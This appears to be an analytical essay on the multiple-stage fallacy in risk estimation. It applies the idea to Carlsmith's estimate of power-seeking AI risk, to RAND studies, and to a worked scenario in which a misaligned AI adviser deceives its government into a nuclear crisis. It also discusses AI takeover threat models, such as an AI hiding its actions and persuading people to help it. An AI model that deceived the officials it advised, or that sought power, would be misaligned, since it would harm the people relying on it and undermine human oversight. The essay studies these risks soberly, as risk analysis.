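Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to set stage probabilities too low. They have learned that events given a 90% chance often happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to say 90% even when it is right. In March 2016, markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Both figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

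The bias toward middling probabilities can also raise the answer. Someone who gives 0.2 to a stage whose true conditional probability is 0.02 raises the estimate for the whole chain tenfold. Middling answers understate the probability of a chain of likely stages and overstate that of a chain of unlikely ones, and most real chains contain both kinds of stage.

Kaufman accepted that an estimator has to guard against this, and suggested looking for inconsistent answers. If you give a 50% chance to your country going to war, and also 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China, then either you think it would only fight both at once or you believe war is more likely than not. He found such a problem in the first version of his cryonics estimate, which had so many categories for "other" failures that together they came to 75%. He reduced them in the second version.

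Kaufman answered the last charge, about motive, by saying that he had wanted cryonics to work, had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if the result had been high enough. That is a good defence of him, but motives are usually harder to see than the list of stages, so it is easier to check whether merging some of the stages changes the result.

One commenter multiplies stage probabilities to argue against the method itself. The commenter supposes that an estimator has a 90% chance of not underestimating the probability of the first of six stages, and that this chance falls to 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest because conditional probabilities get harder to judge. These multiply to 8%, which the commenter takes as the chance that the model is correct. But this assumes a correct model must avoid an underestimate at every stage, when an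 overestimate at one stage can make up for an underestimate at another.

### Carlsmith and Soares

The best-known dispute over this way of estimating AI risk began in April 2021, when Joe Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy circulated a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the path into six stages and estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Nate Soares (2021), then the head of MIRI, gave his own quick figures for the same stages in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

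| Stage, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 95% |
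| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 95% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Soares thought that Carlsmith's style of argument was partly responsible for his low estimate of 5%. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at each stage, so n stages give 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had used both a six-stage and a three-stage version, and his 5% falls between those two results.

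Soares then tested himself. He had already got 77% from the three-stage version, and he predicted that his off-the-cuff answers to the six-stage version would give a lower figure. They gave 69%, which he took as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either. This is a rare case of someone measuring the bias in his own estimates, but the effect is small and comes from one person, and the two versions differ slightly in wording.

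The number of stages can't explain much of the gap between 5% and 69%, because both men used the same six. Their figures differ by at most a factor of 2.4 at each stage, but together the differences multiply to a factor of more than 13. The third and fifth stages account for a factor of five. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether safe AI is hard to build and whether unsafe AI would win, and changing the arithmetic wouldn't resolve it.

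Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do contain more separate conditions than others. The claim that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires several unlikely events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities. Where a single hidden cause drives several stages, he recommended making that cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, the premise might be that "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner". The shared-capability calculation in the nuclear example follows the same advice by making the AI's capability a premise that comes before the stages.

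Soares also proposed testing for bias in the other direction by writing survival as a chain of stages too. He suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who cautiously gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, since a less competent research culture might still solve an easy problem. This is the same objection about optional stages, applied here to a pessimistic argument.

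Another critic of the method thinks people overemphasize missed routes and underemphasize correlation. Most of Carlsmith's premises seem necessary for almost any catastrophe of this kind, so few routes bypass them, and Carlsmith said much the same to Soares. For evidence of correlation, the critic looked at the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to each of its six stages. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of stages, reviewers who gave a higher probability for one stage tended to give a higher probability for the other.

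The probability of so many positive results would be only 0.4% if the 15 pairs were independent coin tosses, but they aren't, because the same few reviewers produced them all. The critic also left out one anonymous reviewer, filled in some of Soares's figures by assumption, and admitted that readers should put almost no trust in the result. And the correlations show that pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every stage, which doesn't mean that the events themselves are linked.

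The outcomes of early stages still matter to an estimator who is unsure which reviewer to believe. If those stages went as the pessimists predicted, the estimator would have reason to trust the pessimists more about the later ones, even without being able to follow their reasoning. Carlsmith accepted a version of this argument. One of the few possible links he could think of between his stages was that Yudkowsky might be "right about stuff in general".

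### Whether it is enough to say "I am conditioning"

A more recent exchange concerns people who know about the fallacy and say they have avoided it. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He divided the argument into five stages. He put the chance that someone builds such AI at 90%, and the chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe at 30%. If it did fail, he gave a 30% chance that better methods would fail too, then a 40% chance that people wouldn't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI would be able to defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%, which he considered alarmingly high.

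Bentham's Bulldog said he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He thought his estimate clearly differed from Silver's forecast, because Trump seemed very likely to pass the remaining stages if he had passed three, whereas the world might well still be saved if ordinary training had failed. He also thought it reasonable to become more sceptical of an argument with many controversial steps.

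Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that saying you are conditioning doesn't mean you have done it well enough. He particularly criticized his opponent's appeal to "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by how uncertain such things generally are and ignoring the details. His counterexample is the chance that humanity survives the next hundred years with superintelligent AI, which requires surviving 2026, then 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might consider a 99% chance of survival a fair outside view for that year, but using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within those hundred years.

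In that example the error makes catastrophe look too likely, because survival is the outcome that needs every step to succeed. The example supports Harms's criticism of the outside view, but it also shows that pessimists can commit the fallacy too, since it lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the estimator describes as a chain of steps.

Harms is right that a statement of intent proves little, but a critic who only names the fallacy hasn't shown which number is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training a 70% chance of success and, if that failed, gave more sophisticated methods the same chance. The failure of ordinary training would suggest that the problem is harder than he had hoped, so his figure for the sophisticated methods should be lower than his stand-alone figure for them. It may already be, but readers can't tell because he doesn't give the stand-alone figure.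 If he started at 70% and forgot to update, and the right conditional figure were 50%, the product would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%. Giving both figures for each stage would let others see how much the estimator has updated and argue about whether it is enough.

Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. People might deliberately use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, which Bentham's Bulldog separately gave an 8% chance. Humanity might also lose control gradually, without any single AI defeating it.

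### Stories that seem too likely

In defending his estimate, Bentham's Bulldog also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake. In the conjunction fallacy, someone judges two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by describing Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because everyone who fits it also fits the first.

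Critics blamed the wording, because "bank teller" could be read as a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When the researchers removed that ambiguity, 57% of participants still made the mistake. In another version, participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, and the share of wrong answers fell from 85% to about 20%, although some later studies found no such improvement. This is a reason to think in terms of 10,000 imaginary cases, as in the tables for the nuclear chain, instead of bare probabilities.

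Another of their experiments is closer to the nuclear scenario. Around 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of policy experts how likely it was that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in the following year. The average answer was 1%. A second group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations, and their average was 4%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any year in which both things happen is also a year in which relations break off. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier for the experts to believe.

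The five-stage chain has the same structure, because each stage gives a reason for the next. A reader who finds the chain convincing could easily give a higher probability to a nuclear crisis caused by an AI adviser than to a nuclear crisis from any cause.

People also overestimate the probability of long conjunctions when there is no story. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, even though the chance of winning that bet is only 0.9⁷, or 48%. They seem to have started from the 90% chance for a single draw and not adjusted down far enough. The draws were independent and everyone knew the odds, so neither correlation nor wishful thinking can explain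 the result.

These experiments don't contradict Yudkowsky's argument, because they concern a different procedure. People tend to overestimate a chain's probability when they judge the whole chain at once. Judging each stage separately and then multiplying avoids Bar-Hillel's mistake, because the arithmetic lowers the number, but the stage probabilities may have been too low to begin with. Yudkowsky warns that a bad multi-stage estimate can be more persuasive to someone who has read about the conjunction fallacy. An estimator can use both procedures and treat a large gap between the answers as a sign that at least one of them is wrong.

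### How the charges apply to the nuclear chain

The starting figure of 0.36% is flawed because it uses stand-alone probabilities, as if the stages were independent. Allowing for an AI whose capability helps it through the first three stages raised the result to 0.79%, though the inputs were still illustrative.

Updating too little would cause a smaller error here than it did in Silver's forecast. Trump was the same candidate throughout, so each win was evidence about his chances in the next contest. Laplace's formula would give a chain of five such stages a probability of 1/6. That figure would be absurd for the nuclear chain, because its later stages depend on a rival government and on missile flight times. An estimator should make the largest updates within one government, from trust to assessment and from assessment to trigger, and update downwards where success brings closer scrutiny.

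Middling answers are a more serious worry. The five inputs in the running example all lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and nobody derived them from evidence. The evidence pointed to middling values for trust and assessment, a high one for the trigger in the case of India and Pakistan, a middling or high one for the response, and a low one for compression. Suppose these words mean 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. The product is then 0.56%, close to the example's original result, because the higher trigger and the lower compression partly cancel. The product now depends most on the value chosen for compression. If "low" means 0.2, the product is 2.3%, and if it means 0.02, the product is 0.23%. A middling value for compression would therefore exaggerate the risk.

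It seems unlikely that stages were added to make the risk look small, since there are only five and people who describe this scenario usually do so to warn about it. Merging the stages is still a useful check. In the running example, trust and assessment together have a probability of 0.15, and the last three stages together have 0.024. These estimates imply that if a government trusted its AI and wrongly believed that a rival was preparing to attack, the chance of a nuclear crisis would be only 2.4%. An estimator who would have said 10% if asked directly has two inconsistent estimates and has to revise one of them. Using 10% raises the probability of the whole chain from 0.36% to 1.5%. The direct answer isn't necessarily better, because people tend to overrate the probability of events that form a coherent story, as a frightened government and a nuclear crisis do.

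Whether any stage is optional depends on the target event. Here that event is a nuclear crisis that an advisory AI brings about from peacetime, which seems possible without all five stages. A government that wrongly expects an attack might consider using nuclear weapons before its rival has made any military reply. The false alarm of January 1995, when a research rocket led Yeltsin to activate his nuclear briefcase, involved no exchange of military moves. If a crisis can skip stages, the five-stage product is too low, because it covers only the case where all five happen. The size of the error depends on how often a crisis would arise by another route when one of the stages doesn't happen.

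## When alternative routes should be counted

Whether to count other routes depends on the target event. If the event is "this adviser completes these five stages", the product of the five conditional probabilities is the whole answer, because a crisis that came about differently would be a different event. The broader event "AI brings about a nuclear crisis" includes many routes, and the product covers only one of them.

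The target event in this scenario lies in between, because it requires an adviser but allows the adviser to skip a stage. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. The AI Frontiers commentary says that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon", though humans might. Human leaders make every decision in the five-stage chain, so writers could disagree about whether humans or AI started a war that grew out of it.

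| Route to a nuclear crisis | This adviser completes the five stages | An advisory AI brings about the crisis | AI of any kind brings about the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident that the AI didn't cause sets off the misled government | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The misled government weighs nuclear use before the rival has replied | No | Counts | Counts |
| A misaligned adviser in the rival's capital starts the crisis | No | Counts | Counts |
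| A later adviser succeeds after this one has failed | No | Counts | Counts |
| People outside government fool a leader with AI-made video | No | No | Counts |
| The crisis arises without any AI | No | No | No |

### Stages that happen without the AI, or don't happen

An estimator can easily count the incidents in the first row twice, because the trigger stage already includes incidents that the AI had no part in. The estimator should add natural triggers only if the original figure left them out.

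Such a crisis still counts as added risk if the government would have let the incident pass had there been no false alarm. But if its leaders would have made the same move anyway, and the rival would have responded the same way, the AI has added no risk.

A crisis can also skip a stage. In the running example with independent stages, 600 of 10,000 imaginary cases pass the trigger stage, and in 420 of them the rival makes no military reply. Suppose that in 5% of those 420 cases a government still weighs nuclear use in haste. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrations, not estimates.) That adds 21 cases to the 36 that pass all five stages, and the total rises from 0.36% to 0.57%. The two groups can be added because only one includes a military reply, so no case is counted twice.

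False material from outside government can bypass the adviser. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) discusses deepfakes, which are convincing but false videos, images and recordings made with AI. A deepfake might convince a leader that a rival had mobilised or launched a first strike. This route would require neither a trusted AI nor an earlier exchange of military moves. American law also lets the president order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone.

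The real examples are milder. In 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, but they kept fighting. In 2023 another led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. Officials who heard of a missile attack would also compare the report with satellite and other data, which is how people caught the false alarms of 1983 and 1995. This route seems to warrant a low probability, though Dumbacher is right that a deception lasting only a few minutes could matter if it came at the wrong time. If the government was already alarmed, a fake video might be the incident in the trigger stage, and the chain would already include that case.

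Dumbacher also fears that an AI interpreting warning data could report an attack that isn't happening. That would be an error rather than misalignment. An estimator has to decide and state whether the target event includes mistakes, because they may well be more common than misalignment.

An adviser on the other side might alarm its own government and start a separate crisis, which is another route. Or it might make its government more likely to hit back after the first government has moved, which only raises the conditional probability of the response stage. Adding a route and also raising that probability for the same piece of advice counts the advice twice.

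### The chance of at least one

For two routes A and B, the probability that at least one leads to a crisis is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term corrects for overlap. Without it, the cases in which both routes succeed would count twice. When there are many routes, it is easier to work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract that from 1. If the routes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

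P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This formula needs independence, just as multiplying stand-alone probabilities does. A version that holds for any two routes is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The second term counts route B only in the cases where route A has failed. This form is usually the easiest to use because the estimator considers how many new crises each route adds. Even if the overlap is unknown, the total is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities.

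The same correction applies to crises that would have happened anyway. Suppose other causes have a 10% chance of producing a nuclear crisis in some period, and the AI chain independently has a 3.5% chance. The chance of at least one crisis is 1 − 0.9 × 0.965, or 13.15%. The AI adds 3.15 percentage points, not 3.5, because in some cases a crisis would have happened without it. The correction is small here, but it grows with the background risk. If the adviser also prevented some crises, the total would be lower, and the added risk could be negative even though the adviser might still cause a crisis.

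### Adding a natural trigger

How much natural triggers add to the estimate depends on what the trigger stage already covers. Suppose that its probability of 0.4 covers only incidents involving the AI, and that there is also a 30% chance of a natural incident that would set off the misled government. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one trigger is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. If the stages are also independent, the probability of the whole chain rises from 0.36% to 0.52%, an increase of almost half.

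In the version where high capability raises the probability of every stage, the same 30% has much less effect. A highly capable AI's chance at the trigger stage rises only from 0.8 to 0.86. A less capable AI's chance rises more, from 0.3 to 0.51, but such systems account for very little of the risk because they usually fail at other stages.

| Effect of high capability | Original probability | With a 30% natural trigger |
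|---|---|---|
| None, so the stages are independent | 0.36% | 0.52% |
| Raises the first three stages | 0.79% | 0.91% |
| Raises all five stages | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Counting natural triggers therefore raises the estimate by a smaller proportion if the estimator has already corrected for correlation. Adding the 0.16 points from the first row to the 3.5% gives 3.7%, which happens to be close to the correct figure, but multiplying 3.5% by the same ratio gives 5.1%, which is too high. It is safer to add the new route to the model and recalculate.

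### Ten opportunities instead of one

The running example covers one system's entire time as an adviser, so the example's probability already includes repeated attempts by that system. Other systems, such as the model that replaces it or an adviser in another capital, add further opportunities, but each would also have to be misaligned and make an attempt.

Suppose there are ten such systems, each with a 3.5% chance of bringing about a crisis. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%. But the 3.5% is a weighted average of about 17% for highly capable systems and 0.06% for the rest. If all ten systems have the same capability, their chances are not independent, because they all have the 17% chance or all have the 0.06% chance.

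The probability of at least one success is about 85% in the 20% of cases where they are highly capable, and 0.6% in the other 80%. The weighted average is about 17%.

| Number of advisers | Independent chances | Same capability throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 30% | 17% |
| 100 | 97% | 25% |

The last row is unrealistic, but it shows that independent chances eventually add up to near certainty, whereas if capability is the same across all opportunities, further ones add little to the total probability once a highly capable system would almost certainly have succeeded.

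Correlation makes it more likely that every stage succeeds but less likely that at least one adviser does, and the first effect is larger here. If both the stages and the advisers were independent, ten advisers at 0.36% each would give a total of 3.5%. With shared capability, the figure for each adviser rises to 3.5%, and the total for ten is 17%. Treating the ten advisers as independent at 3.5% each would give 30%, which is too high because it allows for correlation only where it raises the risk.

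The size of the second effect depends on how much capability matters. If capability affects only the first three stages, which seemed the more defensible assumption, the chance for one adviser is 0.79%. For ten advisers, it is 7.6% if they are independent and 6.9% if they share the same capability, a small difference given such rough inputs. The chance for real successors would probably fall between the two columns, since a new model shares much with the old one but is usually more capable.

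All of these totals assume that one failure has no effect on the next attempt. But a government that caught an adviser misleading it might withdraw every copy and warn its allies. Suppose the ten equally capable advisers serve one after another, officials discover half of the failed attempts, and they stop using such systems after the first discovery. The probability of at least one success then falls from 17% to about 6%. Undiscovered failures give no such protection, so the number of opportunities matters most where nobody investigates why an assessment was wrong.

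### Several "unlikely" routes taken together

Two RAND studies assess AI's routes to disaster one at a time, though neither concerns exactly the event in this scenario. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), an article by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers the start of a major war. According to RAND's summary, AI could give a state new opportunities for aggression, frighten a rival into attacking before the balance of power shifts, make war cheaper, or cause upheaval at home that leaders try to deflect abroad. Military AI could also act by accident, and decision-support tools could give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice, which is the route closest to the advisory AI. The researchers conclude that such scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly.

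War may be likely even if each of the six routes is unlikely to succeed. If each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 5% if they all succeeded or failed together, 26% if they were independent, and 30% if no two could succeed together. American intelligence agencies officially use "unlikely" for probabilities between 20% and 45%. Six independent routes at 20% each would give a 74% chance that at least one succeeded.

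Burdette and his co-authors almost certainly didn't mean that. The "Probably won't" in their title reads as a verdict on all six routes together. If the total probability is at most 20%, and the routes are independent and equally likely, each has a chance of at most about 3.7%. An estimator who applies "unlikely" to each route separately and then combines all six will get a much higher total than the paper's conclusion implies.

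Their reasons for optimism also apply to every route, so the routes are not independent. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the danger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these restraints are strong, so that each route has a 1% chance of leading to war, and a 10% chance that they are weak, so that each has a 41% chance. Each route still has an overall chance of 5%, but the probability of at least one war across the six routes is 15%, well below the 26% for independent routes. Most of that 15% comes from the possibility that the restraints are weak, so studying the restraints would be more useful than looking for a seventh route.

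Experts disagree widely about how likely even a single route is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals who fear it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low extreme on the likelihood of a preventive war over such fears, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. A rival's fear could be dangerous even if the feared advantage is technically impossible. This route may therefore depend more on what governments believe about AI than on what any AI adviser can do. That is a reason to leave it out of the estimate for an advisory AI and count it separately in a broader estimate.

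Some routes may even be negatively correlated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That could make them less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the danger from a rogue AI. Negative correlation has little effect on the total when the routes are improbable. Two routes at 5% each give a total of 9.75% if they are independent, 10% if they never occur together, and only 5% if they always do. An estimator should therefore worry more about missing a positive correlation than a negative one.

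### Extinction is a different event

RAND's other study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers nuclear war, pathogens and climate change separately. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American that an AI would need all four of these things to kill off humanity: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without humans.

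All three routes are strongly correlated because they need the same four capabilities. If the chance that an AI ever had all four were 5% (again an illustrative figure), the combined probability of extinction by these routes could not exceed 5%, however many methods the AI could choose from. Similarly, in the nuclear scenario, routes that all start with a trusted adviser can't together be more probable than the adviser winning that trust.

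According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers considered governments deliberately putting AI into nuclear decisions, deception that leads people to use nuclear weapons, and unauthorised control by an AI. They found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that the study still regards deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. These positions are consistent because humanity could survive a nuclear war that killed billions. The finding is about extinction, so it is not evidence that an AI-made nuclear crisis is improbable.

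The Observatory has two broader objections. It sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and it thinks an AI could take control without killing everyone and then cause extinction at its own pace. As an example of how few deaths can lead to a surrender, it cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction. That answers a complaint that the study understated the danger of nuclear war, but not the objection about missing methods, since an unlisted way of causing extinction would still fall within the study's scope.

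Judging routes separately can also miss combinations. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable, a capable adversary might realistically use several methods together, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The "at least one" formula doesn't cover such combinations, because methods that would each fail alone might succeed together. In a nuclear crisis, a misled government and a false report from outside might likewise be dangerous only together. If the estimator thinks this is plausible, the combination needs its own probability, counted only in the cases where neither route would have been enough alone.

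### Long lists and missing branches

The multiple-stage fallacy also works in reverse. Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can list many routes to it and give each a modest probability. Ten independent routes give a total of 9.6% if each has a probability of 1%, and 40% if each has a probability of 5%. Usually the writer gives no numbers and says only that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and readers infer a high total.

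There is good evidence that detailed lists inflate probability estimates. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. One group put the probability of death from natural causes at 58%. Other participants judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The totals should have been equal, because the three categories cover all natural causes and don't overlap.

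Tversky and Koehler called splitting a category into its parts "unpacking". They thought that a more detailed description reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid. A later, simpler explanation is that random error tends to pull people's judgements towards the middle of the scale, which raises the small probabilities of the parts more than the larger probability of the whole. On either explanation, a longer list of parts gives a higher total even when the actual risk is the same.

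The unpacked total may be the more accurate one, since a person who has forgotten a real danger should raise their estimate when reminded of it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1978 how much people can forget. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

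People who saw the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without three branches, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. This second group should have given about 47% to "all other problems", but gave only 14%. When a different three branches were missing, the figure should have been 61% but was only 23%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow fully for what was missing. In another version, people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches, which is the unpacking effect again.

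The two biases have opposite effects. Readers who see only the five-stage chain will probably give too little weight to everything outside it, including routes they would readily recognize if someone named them. A list of twenty routes will probably lead them to too high a total, particularly if several describe the same misled government under different names. The fault-tree participants had to make their shares add up to 100%, so inflating one branch meant shrinking another. Someone estimating nuclear risk has no such constraint, so each new route can raise the total.

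One remedy is to compare the total with a direct estimate, as with merged stages, but to make that estimate before listing the routes. Another is to count only the cases each route adds. In the running example, 36 of 10,000 cases reach a crisis through all five stages, and the missing military reply accounts for another 21. For the next route, the estimator should ask how many of the remaining 9,943 cases would end in a crisis because of it. Routes that overlap heavily with the first two will add few cases. The estimator can give a separate number for any routes still unlisted.

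## Checking the estimate against the nuclear record

We can't refute an estimate of 0.79% or 3.5% by waiting to see what happens, because either figure is compatible with both a crisis and no crisis. We can still compare it with published models of nuclear war and with the record since 1945, or ask the same question in a different way and see whether the answers agree.

Few models are available to compare the estimate with. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) searched the literature and found only nine earlier studies that modelled or quantified the probability of nuclear war.

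### From a Cuban crisis to full-scale war

In March 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one cause of war, a crisis over Cuba, and divided it into four steps, which he explains in a student handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

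| Step | Hellman's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1/3 | One crisis from the three events |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | What participants thought in 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement |
| All four | 0.02–0.5% a year | Product |

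Hellman notes that he can multiply these figures because they are conditional probabilities. He calls the result a lower bound, since it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba.

Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have given ranges for the first two steps as well, because three events are a small sample and there could easily have been one or five. But the number of events doesn't affect his result. Three events in 50 years is 6% a year, and one in three became a crisis, which gives 2% a year. Five events would have given 10% and one in five, which is also 2%. The estimate is weak because it rests on only one crisis. Hellman accepts that someone could argue for 1% or 4% instead.

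The third step matters more. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the Americans had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to go above 1%, but it doesn't show that the minimum should be 10%. With Bundy's figure, the low end of the result would fall from 0.02% to 0.002% a year, so the result is a lower bound only for someone who accepts the inputs.

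Hellman may also have multiplied by one step too many. He thought Kennedy's odds probably referred to full-scale nuclear war, in which case they already cover the fourth step. He included that step anyway to avoid seeming alarmist. Without it, the result would be 0.2–1% a year, so this is a real example of an optional stage lowering an estimate.

### False alarms in calm and in crisis

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different cause, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Its fault tree follows the American warning procedure. When one type of sensor indicates an attack, operators hold a conference to check the warning. If a second type also indicates an attack, they hold a more senior conference. If the participants in that conference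 have high confidence in the warning, the president joins a third and decides whether to launch. The paper assumes that Russia's procedure is roughly equivalent.

The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises. In calm periods, the model requires both satellites and radar to indicate an attack. In a crisis, one unresolved warning from either can be enough to reach the president. A crisis is therefore a common cause, because it both makes leaders more likely to believe a warning and lets a warning skip a stage.

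Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as random events with an average rate. They represented the uncertain inputs as probability distributions and sampled from these many times to produce a distribution of results. They ran the model under two assumptions about calm periods. In the "Danger Calm" case, leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, so the annual rate is the sum of the calm and crisis rates. In the "Safe Calm" case, leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, so the annual rate includes only the crisis rate.

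The researchers used the model to compare ways of reducing the risk of inadvertent war. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where all three worked, lowering the alert level part of the time and making it easier to tell a real submarine attack from a false alarm each reduced that risk. The institute cautions that either change could also affect the risk of deliberate war, which the model leaves out.

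The false-alarm rates come from American systems between 1977 and 1983, which is an obvious weakness. A bigger problem for the AI scenario is that the model takes the probability of a crisis as an input, so nothing in the tree can cause one. A misaligned adviser might cause a crisis and also make its government more likely to believe a false alarm, so the estimator would need to add the adviser above the branches for both events.

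### Fourteen scenarios and no estimate

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every way in which a nuclear war could start. They found 14 scenarios and sorted them into two groups. In six of them, a state knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons but feels threatened enough to strike first. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already begun, because of a false alarm or because a weapon has exploded by accident or in the hands of terrorists. The annual rate of nuclear war is

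(rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

High tension between states tends to raise all four terms, so estimating them separately and multiplying the averages can understate the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that tension is high 10% of the time, and that threats are then five times as frequent and five times as likely to lead to a strike. Averaged over all days, each term is 1.4 times its calm level, and their product is 1.96. But the actual rate of strikes is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25, or 3.4 times the calm level. The estimator has to average the conditional probability of a strike over threats instead of days, because many of the threats come when tension is high.

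Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to estimate any probabilities because that would have required too much guesswork. Patricia Lewis and her co-authors argued in 2014 that many such incidents came very close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

The model is a useful check on the AI chain because it shows where the chain would fit. Baum and colleagues describe "one-sided tensions", in which one state feels threatened and the other does not. A government that an AI has wrongly alarmed is in that position. The AI is therefore a new cause of some of the 14 scenarios and shouldn't be added as a separate one. Critics could fairly object that a model without numbers can't be tested, and that its categories overlap. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, belongs to several scenarios,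 so counting it in full under each would exaggerate the total.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

The simplest check is to estimate the chance of nuclear use directly from the historical record, without stages. States have gone 81 years without using nuclear weapons in war, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance, or about 1.2%, that one will be used in the coming year.

This figure depends partly on the formula's starting assumption that all annual probabilities are equally likely. Another assumption statisticians often use, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives 0.6%. The record is much more useful for ruling out high probabilities than for choosing between low ones.

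| Constant annual chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8% |
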